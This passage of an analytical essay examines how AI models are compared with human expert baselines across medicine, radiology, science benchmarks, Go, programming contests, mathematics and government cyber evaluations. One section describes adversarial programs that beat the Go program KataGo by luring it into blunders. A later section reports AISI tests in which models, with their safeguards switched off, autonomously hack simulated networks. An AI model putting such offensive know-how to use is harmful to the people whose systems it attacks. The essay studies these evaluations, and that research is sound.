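At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the better of the two physicians about 42. By admission the difference had shrunk to two patients, 62 against 60, which could easily be chance. The two physicians differed by more than two patients at every stage. The scorers also gave identical marks in only 54% of cases, with a κ of 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

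These results seem to conflict with the script concordance study because the two tests measure different skills. In the emergency experiment, a list of diagnoses scores well if it includes the right one, so knowing many diseases helps. In the script concordance test, the diagnosis is given and the test taker judges how much one fact should raise or lower its likelihood. A model can be good at the first task and poor at the second. A hospital that wants a system to suggest diagnoses a tired doctor has missed should give more weight to Brodeur and colleagues. The script concordance results matter more if the system will decide when to stop investigating.

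Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when they had little information. This is consistent with o1's results at triage, where it also did its worst but had its largest lead over the physicians because they did even worse.

### Do the scores reward long lists?

In the *Science* study's most widely quoted result, o1-preview had a median score of 89% on five cases about what to do next for a patient, against 34% for physicians who used ordinary references. A critic who writes as allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the marking scheme produced much of this gap. One question, on how to investigate unexplained weight loss, has 22 items worth 19 points in total and subtracts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. A scan of the abdomen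 earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. A candidate who lists everything will collect most of the points, more than a doctor who names only the four tests that matter can.

In one case from a separate published set, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. Graders marked the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark. The scale for lists of diagnoses is also too lenient on long answers, because a list gets full marks if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in it. Across 101 cases from this set, o1-preview's first suggestion was correct in 66.3%, and its first ten included the correct diagnosis in 81.2%.

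The criticism also covers the comparison groups, because in all but the emergency experiment the physicians' scores came from earlier publications, with other graders. For the headline result, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the same five cases that the physicians had answered, so allenlimd is wrong to add that the cases differed. Differences between graders remain a fair objection, though they would have to be very large to explain the 55-point gap.

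Long lists don't fully explain o1-preview's lead either, because on the 101 published cases it beat the physicians on its first suggestion alone as well as on its first ten. In the emergency experiment, the gap may have shrunk partly because most cases are clear to everyone once the test results are in. The critic's conclusion that o1 was "narrowly better" when information was sparse and equivalent at admission is fair for the comparison with the stronger physician, but o1 still led the other physician by nine patients at admission.

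Brodeur has acknowledged the problem of unnecessary tests, warning in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) that a model could name the right diagnosis and "also suggest unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm". A marking scheme could subtract points for tests that carry risk or cost. Until graders rescore the answers that way, the 89% is good evidence that o1-preview suggests more options than physicians do, but weak evidence that it manages patients better.

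In the first version of their paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) reported superhuman performance in every experiment. One experiment used six diagnostic cases that their owners had kept secret for decades to prevent memorisation. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for physicians using ordinary references, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). The more cautious version published in *Science* dropped "superhuman" from its title and acknowledged that o1-preview was not always clearly better than earlier models.

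Independent experts praised the blinding and the use of real records but objected to drawing broader conclusions from the results. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the task was a second opinion from written notes, while emergency doctors also examine patients, work in teams and decide in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that nobody had analysed which patients o1 got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among the elderly or people who speak little English, the 67% average would not show it.

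### Specialists, trainees and the gap between them

AI does less well when many studies are combined, mostly because the models are older. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies published up to June 2024, most of which tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The models were 52.1% accurate overall. Expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the models (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 27.1), and non-expert physicians were 0.6 points more accurate (−14.5 to 15.7). The second interval is too wide to show whether the models were more or less accurate than non-experts.

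The pooled figures are a poor known-groups comparison, so they are weak evidence that AI in 2024 worked at the level of a non-expert doctor. Only 17 of the 83 studies compared models with physicians. Eight used experts, six used non-experts, and only three used both. Most of the contrast between experts and non-experts therefore comes from different studies with different cases, and harder cases in one set could create or hide a gap. Takita and colleagues also rated 76% of all 83 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of small test sets and unknown training data.

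*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists, trainees and AI models on 50 difficult X-rays and scans collected from several institutions. Each image supported one definite diagnosis, and test takers could give only one answer. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok 4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%.

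The large gap between radiologists and trainees makes the test useful for judging a model's level. The gap is partly by design, because Datta and colleagues chose cases that separate novices from experts and left out the common findings that make up most of a radiologist's daily work. GPT-5's score of 30% therefore doesn't mean it would misread 70% of ordinary scans.

Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51% through its web interface and an average of 57% over three runs through its programming interface. The paper called it the first general-purpose model to outperform trainees. The jump from 30% is large and real, but the claim about trainees rests on their overall average of 45%, which doesn't fit the rest of the original paper. There the trainees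 averaged 57% on the 24 CT scans, 58% on the 13 MRI scans and 53% on the 13 X-rays, and an overall average cannot be lower than all of its parts. Weighted by the number of cases, these figures give 56%, and the scores by body system give about 55%. If those breakdowns are right, Gemini 3.0 Pro was roughly level with the trainees.

The second version of the test, from 2026, has 200 cases and takes confidence into account. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that readers rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A correct answer earns points in line with the stated confidence, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a reader has a probability *p* of being right and *v* points are at stake, the expected score is

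*pv* − (1 − *p*)*v* = *v*(2*p* − 1),

which is positive only when *p* is above one half. A reader who is less than 50% sure should say so.

Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. Equal accuracy can produce very different totals because an answer given with full confidence earns ten points if it is right and loses ten if it is wrong. A reader who correctly diagnoses 100 of the 200 cases with full confidence and says "I don't know" to the rest scores 1,000, while a reader who gets the same number right but guesses wrong on the rest with full confidence scores zero. Overconfidence therefore still separated models from specialists in 2026, a year after McCoy and colleagues described it, although the two tests measure it differently.

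### Who the human experts were

All of these comparisons depend on human baselines, which can be poor. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei and colleagues (2025) present a checklist for running and reporting baselines. It covers whom the researchers recruited and how, how many people took part, what they were paid, and how much time and which tools they had. After using it to review 115 published baselines, Wei and colleagues concluded that common practice is neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support strong claims about models outperforming people.

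The number of people matters because experts differ from one another. If the true averages of individual specialists have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n* of them has a standard error of

*s* / √*n*.

If *s* is 10 points, an invented but plausible value, the standard error is about 7 points for the two attending physicians in the Boston study, 5 points for the four radiologists and 0.6 points for the 300 attending physicians in the script concordance study. A confidence interval that reflects only the number of cases, like those in the first radiology paper, omits this uncertainty. Adding cases does not reduce the uncertainty, because the same few people read them all.

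Tools can also shift a baseline. On the five management cases that o1-preview answered so well, the median score was 34% for physicians with ordinary references and 41% for physicians who could also use GPT-4. Which baseline is fair depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A hospital choosing between a model and its present staff should let the staff use whatever they normally use, including AI, while a researcher measuring what doctors know from memory should take the references away.

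Pay and motivation are harder to see in published results. Paid specialists have less reason to try hard than exam candidates do, and their careless answers lower the human score, which makes the model look better. Researchers can reduce the problem by paying for correct answers and by reporting how long people spent on the test.

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Much of the talk of "PhD-level" AI rests on GPQA Diamond, its 198 hardest and most carefully checked questions. Two baselines for GPQA Diamond are both described as domain experts' scores, but one is 81.2% and the other is 69.7%. Differences in recruitment produced this gap of about 23 questions.

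The higher figure, about 81%, comes from the specialists who checked the questions when Rein and colleagues built the benchmark. Questions entered the Diamond set largely on the condition that these specialists had answered them correctly or could explain their mistake afterwards. Their score is therefore partly a result of how the questions were chosen, and new experts would probably do worse. The lower figure, about 70%, comes from people with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited for the launch of o1 in September 2024. OpenAI reported about 78% for o1, which is between the scores of the two expert groups.

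Leading models have since passed both figures, so the choice no longer affects who is ahead on GPQA. It will matter again on the next hard benchmark, and it matters for government testers who compare models with PhD holders. A doctorate covers a narrow field, so someone with a PhD in genetics may do little better than an educated outsider on an organic chemistry question. An evaluator who reports an "expert" score should say how closely each person's field matched the questions they answered.

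### When the experts' answers are wrong

Even a careful baseline depends on an answer key, and at the top of a field experts write the key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) asked specialists for unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a numerical or symbolic answer that nobody could guess, and received 50. A leading expert in the area could solve most of them in about a day or less. No group of people took the test, so the human reference is the contributors' own solutions.

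One problem, about a theoretical object called a black string, shows how narrow the relevant expertise is. The solver has to find an earlier paper set in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. A physicist who had co-written that paper needed about a day to rework his own calculation, and the researchers estimate that other experts would have needed several days before modern AI. Few physicists could have attempted more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

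OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and software tools, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of about $2.30 per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21. No model solved the remaining problem, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve and is worded slightly loosely.

Astra's score at first appeared lower because its answers differed from the experts' solutions on several more problems. When the experts rechecked their work, they found subtle mistakes, and their corrected solutions matched Astra's answers on all of these problems.

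A simple calculation shows how a faulty key caps the score. Let *a* be the share of problems that a solver gets right and *e* the share of wrong answers in the key. If the two kinds of error are unrelated and a solver's mistakes never happen to match the key's, the measured score is

*a*(1 − *e*).

If one answer in ten in the key is wrong, a perfect solver scores 90%, the same as a solver who is right 90% of the time would score with a perfect key. This hardly mattered when models were much weaker than experts, because nearly every disagreement with the key was the model's error. For the best models, errors in the key can account for most of the remaining gap to 100%.

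Rechecking disagreements fixes only some of these mistakes. If the model and the expert make the same mistake, their answers agree and nobody looks again. Shared errors are unlikely when an answer is a long decimal, but a few are possible because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. Rechecking only the problems that a model failed can raise its score but never lower it. Evaluators could correct for this by having a second expert check a random sample of the agreed answers too.

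Physicists can settle a dispute over an answer by redoing the calculation. Script concordance tests instead score answers by their agreement with a panel of specialists. A model that weighed evidence better than the panel would lose points wherever it disagreed, and no calculation would show that it was right. These tests can show that a model falls short of specialists or resembles them. To show that it exceeds them, evaluators need an outcome that the specialists don't decide, such as what a patient turned out to have.

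Chandra and colleagues limit their claim to problems that someone has already formulated. In their experience, when a problem proves too hard, agents are poor at switching to a simpler one that is equally interesting, and the new problems agents suggest tend to dwell on uninteresting details. They describe this as an impression from their own work and from conversations with colleagues, and have no measurement of it comparable to the 49 out of 50.

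## Ratings and medals won in competition

The rules of chess settle who won a game, so no panel of specialists has to judge the result. Programming contests are almost as clear, because software runs each submitted program on hidden test cases and accepts or rejects it. Ranks won this way seem to be the clearest reference points for rating AI, because a chess title reflects results in chess itself, whereas a licensing exam is a proxy for later work. Machines can also enter the same contests as people, under the same rules. If a program wins as often as grandmasters do, we can say it plays at grandmaster level without a theory of what chess skill is.

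### One number for every player

Chess federations rate players with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A gap of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. After the game, the player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score and *K* is a constant. If *K* is 20, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat, so a rating that is too high soon falls.

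The rating system assumes that one number describes a player's strength against everybody. Under its formula, adding two rating gaps means multiplying the odds of winning. If Anna is rated 200 points above Ben, and Ben 200 above Carla, then Anna's odds against Ben and Ben's odds against Carla are each about 3.2 to 1, and Anna's odds against Carla are 10 to 1, even if the two have never met. By the same reasoning, a program's rating would rank it against people it has never played.

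Rock-paper-scissors shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors. Each wins half of their games, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even contest in every pairing, although the result is certain. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that the system can fail even in simple games with no such cycle. For example, Anna might beat Ben 76% of the time, Ben beat Carla 76% of the time, and Anna beat Carla 76% of the time too. The ranking is clear, but no ratings fit all three results, because the first two imply a gap of 400 points between Anna and Carla and the third implies a gap of 200.

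### A Go program that amateurs can beat

The best-documented failure involves KataGo, a freely available program that plays the board game Go far above the level of human professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it, which won more than 97% of their games against it. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The method also beat other superhuman programs without further training. Strong human players, including amateurs, could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

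Under Elo's formula, a 97% score implies a gap of about 600 points. Rating the adversaries on these games alone would place them about 600 points above a program that no professional can match in normal play, although sound, ordinary play would presumably beat them. If so, the adversaries, the program and the professionals have no single order of strength, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and several of the same researchers tried three defences, including repeated rounds of such training and a different network design, and newly trained adversaries beat all three.

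KataGo's rank is still accurate for games against opponents who simply try to play well. A professional who fell for a trick would study the game and avoid the trick next time, but a finished program doesn't learn between games, so anyone who knows the trick can use it against every copy. A competition rank is therefore weak evidence about work in which other people look for weaknesses, such as screening payments for fraud.

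### Titles in programming contests

On Codeforces, the leading site for programming contests, contestants solve the same problems within the same time limit, and their rankings determine their ratings. Problems are rated on the same scale, and a contestant rated 2400 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2400.

By early 2025, reports credited OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini with Codeforces ratings above 2,700, which would put them in the top 0.1% of participants and earn a person the title of international grandmaster. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included olympiad medallists, checked this with 584 problems collected during live contests, before solutions appeared online. The best model, o4-mini at high effort, earned a rating of 2,116, which is in the top 1.5% and corresponds to the title of master. A contestant rated 2,700 would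 beat one rated 2,116 about 97% of the time. The higher figure came from models that could use tools such as a terminal and web search, which probably explains part of the difference.

No model solved any of the hard problems (rated above 3000), but a person rated 2116 would have less than a 1% chance of solving one, and more than 99.9% of participants fail to. The model's scores on the other problems are more informative. It solved 83% of the easy problems (rated 800 to 2000) and 53.5% of the medium ones (2000 to 3000). If problems were spread evenly across each range, a person rated 2116 would solve about 94% of the easy ones and 19% of the medium ones. The model had only one attempt at each problem, while contestants can resubmit, so its easy score may be a little low, but that can't explain why it did so much better than such a person on medium problems.

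Models' ratings also varied far more across problem types than people's did. The same model performed above grandmaster level in combinatorics and in two standard programming techniques, but at only about 1500 on interactive problems, where a program must make queries to find hidden information. The medallists also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini, a smaller model, with 125 by people of similar rating. The model's failures came more often from a wrong idea and less often from faulty code. Its programs often failed even on the sample inputs printed in the problem, which human contestants normally try before submitting.

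Another comparison from the same month, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini could reach medal level on past problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics and the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Solutions to past contests are public, so the models may have benefited from seeing them in training.

New problems soon gave a similar result. At the 2025 ICPC final that September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, The Decoder reported. Each human team has three students sharing one computer for five hours, so the system worked under very different conditions. Still, the contest left little doubt that machines could solve problems at the top of the human range. Only three months earlier, Zheng and colleagues had described a significant gap between AI models and human grandmasters.

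### Full marks at the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is for contestants under 20 and has a maximum score of 42. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Five human contestants scored the full 42 that year.

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had achieved a perfect score of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 contestants did the same, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and had to submit answers by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human help and that the organisers marked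 the answers. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42.

### Does a medal predict research ability?

Some olympiad medallists become leading mathematicians. Terence Tao won gold in 1988 and the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. Such people spend the years in between learning to do research, so a teenager's medal is a sign of promise and does not show that they can already do research.

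First Proof tests models directly on research problems. In an informal first round in February 2026, OpenAI submitted answers, some of which people had chosen from several attempts. In the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four publicly available systems themselves for up to 24 hours, without human help (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. At least two specialists marked each anonymous solution. Seven of the ten problems received at least one acceptable solution.

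Press reports treated this as a defeat for AI, although no human group took the test. Nature reported that the models had not lived up to the skills of top mathematicians, and Gulf News ran the headline *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026). Each contributor had solved their own problem, with as much time as it needed, so the human score was ten out of ten by design. A leading mathematician given 24 hours for all ten problems, in fields from computability theory to geometry, would probably have solved few of them. The organisers had also tried the problems on several models beforehand and kept only problems that none of them had solved.

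The contributors' estimates of difficulty poorly predicted which problems the systems could solve. A problem about random processes had taken three specialists four to five weeks, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken its author about two weeks at a third of his working time. Three systems solved another problem by adapting the contributor's published proof of a related result. One of them copied his terminology and even his labels without citing him, which the referees said would probably have led a journal to reject a human author's paper immediately.

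By October the best system had improved from seven correct answers to nine, and OpenAI's model from five to seven, according to First Proof (2026). Each of the ten new problems was solved by at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed, so the gain of two answers is only a rough measure of progress.

The October round also gives the clearest evidence about medals. One entrant used Kimi K3, the Moonshot AI model that Das had given full marks on the olympiad in July. It solved none of the ten problems, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Das's marking was informal, and he may have tested an earlier OpenAI model. Even so, full marks on the olympiad evidently did not show which systems could do research.

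### From short proofs to famous conjectures

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for about 80 years. A month later, reporters declared that humans had won. Both results were accurate. A model can solve one famous problem and still fail on several less important ones. The models that companies use for such breakthroughs are also often not yet public, so First Proof could not test them.

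On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. In November, models from Anthropic proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at dinner the evening before had asked whether such a proof was still several years away.

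Days later OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which determines how fast computers can multiply large grids of numbers, is exactly 9/4. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving the lower bound to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field (Aaronson, 2026). Experts' judgments of which problems are hardest are therefore a poor guide to which ones AI will solve next.

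A person who proved any one of these theorems would rank among the world's leading mathematicians. Ranking a model this way is harder, because people choose a few problems and a model can try thousands. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems. Full solutions made up 63% of the results, or about 6% of the problems tried. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Nobody knows what share leading mathematicians would solve on the same terms, so these success rates can't be converted into a human rank.

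Research also includes work that a proof does not test. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Mathematicians also have to explain their proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, described OpenAI's paper on it as "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", in messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). In October, referees judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten First Proof solutions cited earlier work adequately. A mathematician who proves a major theorem can usually explain it and say whose ideas it uses, so readers may wrongly assume the same of a model rated at that level.

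### How long a human ranking stays useful

A ranking of people can place a model only while the model's results fall within the human range. Elo's formula, rearranged, gives the rating gap as

*d* = 400 × log₁₀(*E*/(1 − *E*)).

A model that scores 99% against a champion is about 800 rating points ahead, but one that scores 100% has no finite rating, and further wins don't show how much better it is. AI systems went from master level to a perfect ICPC score in contest programming in about three months, from gold to full marks at the olympiad in a year, and from "humans won" to nine out of ten on First Proof in four months. An AI system's competition rank can be out of date within months, so it needs a date and the version that earned it.

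## Placing models and human ranks on one scale

An Elo rating compares chess players only with other chess players. Comparing models with professionals across many kinds of work requires a scale that covers many tests and many groups of people. One approach estimates a single difficulty scale from a large collection of test results, then places both models and human groups on it. Another labels each task with the experience a person would need to do it, then reports the levels of experience at which a model can do the tasks.

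### One axis for many tests

A single benchmark is informative only for a short time. Weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%, so the benchmark separates models only while they are in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks of different difficulty, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. Their method uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

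*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The research group Epoch AI, which publishes an index of this kind, describes the index's values as abstract numbers. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gives such numbers a meaning by placing people on the same scale. The lab's researchers collected human scores from earlier studies and entered each group of people in the database as if it were a model, so the fitting procedure gave each group a capability value.

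| Group | Value | Human scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Crowd workers: 34.5% on MMLU, 88.4% on school science questions |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Educated people outside their field: 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, 96.8% on school maths, 40% on competition maths, 72.4% on computer tasks |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, 89.8% on MMLU |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), 79.6% on finance tasks |
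| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on competition maths, 90% on a geography test |

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an *α* of 1, the formula predicts 19% for the average human, 39% for the skilled generalist and 63% for the domain expert. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same value as the domain experts. The strongest model in the database, GPT-5, has a value of 2.81, between those of an expert and a committee. Both models date from 2025, so the table does not show where the leading models of late 2026 would fall.

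The human values are far too uncertain to justify two decimal places. The committee's 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems that at least one of several teams, about 40 people in all, solved in four and a half hours. Its 79.6% on finance is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not a test score. The experts' 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate by the benchmark's creators.

The top performer's value comes from two people, the best player on the geography test and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist scored 90% on competition problems of all levels, but the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab applied that score to the hardest level alone, where the medallist would probably have done worse. The researchers forecast that models would reach the top performer's value in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028 that leaves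 out uncertainty about the human value.

### When the average human outranked the experts

The sensible order in the table appeared only after the researchers removed eight of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

The method produces this result because it infers a benchmark's difficulty mainly from how badly models do on it. Some benchmarks, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, are easy for people but hard for models, so they get a high difficulty. Most of the crowd workers' scores came from benchmarks like these, while the skilled generalists had taken almost only hard science tests. In an invented example with *α* = 1, crowd workers who score 84% on a common-sense benchmark with a difficulty of 3 get a value of about 4.7, while experts who score 81% on a science benchmark with a difficulty of 2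 get about 3.5. The experts would have done at least as well on the common-sense benchmark, but they never took it.

The lab's researchers tested whether missing data caused the problem. On tests where average people had scored above 90%, the researchers filled in a score of 100% for generalists and experts. This moved most of the expert groups back above the average human, but the average human's value still came out too high. The researchers attribute this to the remaining gaps in the data, because they had no scores for average people on the hardest tests.

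Complete data would probably put the human groups in the right order, but it could not place people and models correctly relative to each other. Under the formula, whoever has the higher capability has the higher expected score on every benchmark. If a model beats crowd workers on MMLU but loses to them on common-sense puzzles, no single capability value for each can fit both results.

Removing the eight benchmarks is similar to dropping exam questions that show differential item functioning (DIF), which test designers do routinely. The removal is defensible if the label includes the restriction, as in "domain-expert level on technical and scientific tests". But the researchers kept the benchmarks on which people and models roughly agree about what is hard, so the resulting tidy order is not evidence that a single scale works in general.

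On the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the post's claims could not be true, because average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The reader thought the group names obscured the real finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. The researchers replied that they had never said models could replace these people, and that real experts had taken the benchmarks in limited time and done worse than the leading models.

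The researchers were defending a claim about test scores, but the reader was objecting to a claim about doing a job. The defence is sound for GPQA, because specialists took that test, and weaker for the values based on estimates and agreement rates. The reader's complaint about names is also valid, because few people who see "Domain Expert" next to a model's name will think only of closed-ended test questions.

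By the end of August 2026 the same researchers had replaced the single axis with four. Leading models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They had probably passed the average human on abstract puzzles but were still behind the experts. On long tasks that an AI agent does alone, they had just about reached the skilled generalist. This picture is more believable, and it shows why a claim of "expert level" should name the subject it applies to.

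The four-axis version also has weaknesses. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, too few to determine a single answer. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, so the order of those groups is no longer a finding. Even with that assumption, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The olympiad medallist went from top performer in the first version to domain expert in this one, though the score was the same.

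### Labelling tasks by experience

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI, does not infer difficulty from models' results. It labels its hacking tasks by the skill and experience a person would need. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, defines four levels. The table adds the number of tasks at each level in a set of 70 that AISI uses for comparisons over time, from its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

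| Level | Person who could do the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical skills but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years of security work | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years, or a specialist in one area | 19 |
| Expert | At least 10 years, with deep knowledge of several areas | 8 |

The labels are not entirely consistent. The report's glossary gives apprentices one to three years of experience, while its summary gives them less than one, so a manager who compares a model with a junior analyst could have either level of experience in mind.

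In late 2023 the best models succeeded on less than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks, and by the time of the report they averaged 50%. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task. Models still did badly on a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker has to complete a long sequence of steps. AISI published results for the first three of one range's nine stages. Although it tested each stage separately, success rates on the second and third were low.

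Models improved quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version finished the same range in six of ten attempts, and finished a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

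Those two networks were small and undefended. In December AISI reported on Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months building the range, and Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it before 2027.

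The conditions still favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, and no human defenders were watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model solved the range in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. These results overturn the 2025 finding that models fail at long exercises, at least in networks without active defenders.

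### What PhD holders scored

AISI measured human performance in biology and chemistry directly instead of estimating it. It wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each and recruited people with doctorates, or equivalent professional experience, to answer them. They averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology baseline in 2024, and by late 2025 they had exceeded it by up to 60%, a score of about 61%.

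In the measured baselines, people with doctorates got more than half of the questions wrong, although "PhD-level" might suggest a score near 100%. A model trained on a wide range of text has an advantage on a test that covers a whole discipline, and its score is good evidence of broad knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the model could replace a specialist on that specialist's own subject.

AISI's definition of "equivalent" is also broad. One example is four or more years in biosecurity policy, and a policy adviser would probably do worse on laboratory questions than a working biologist. Language models mark at least some of the answers, and AISI says that checking these markers is still a major focus of its work. An AI marker comfortably passed the Polish judgments that human examiners failed, which shows how wrong such marking can be. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier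 AI Trends Report* that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

### Why an expert-level task does not make an expert

AISI's cyber labels describe the person who could do a task, but not everything else that person can do. Someone with ten years in security who solves an expert-level task can almost certainly do the apprentice-level ones too, and can write a report, judge whether an alarm matters and explain the risk to a client. A model that solves the same task may have learned the technique from a document, without the experience that gives a person those other skills. AISI acknowledges this difference in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, noting that AI struggles with some tasks people do quickly and easily completes others they find hard.

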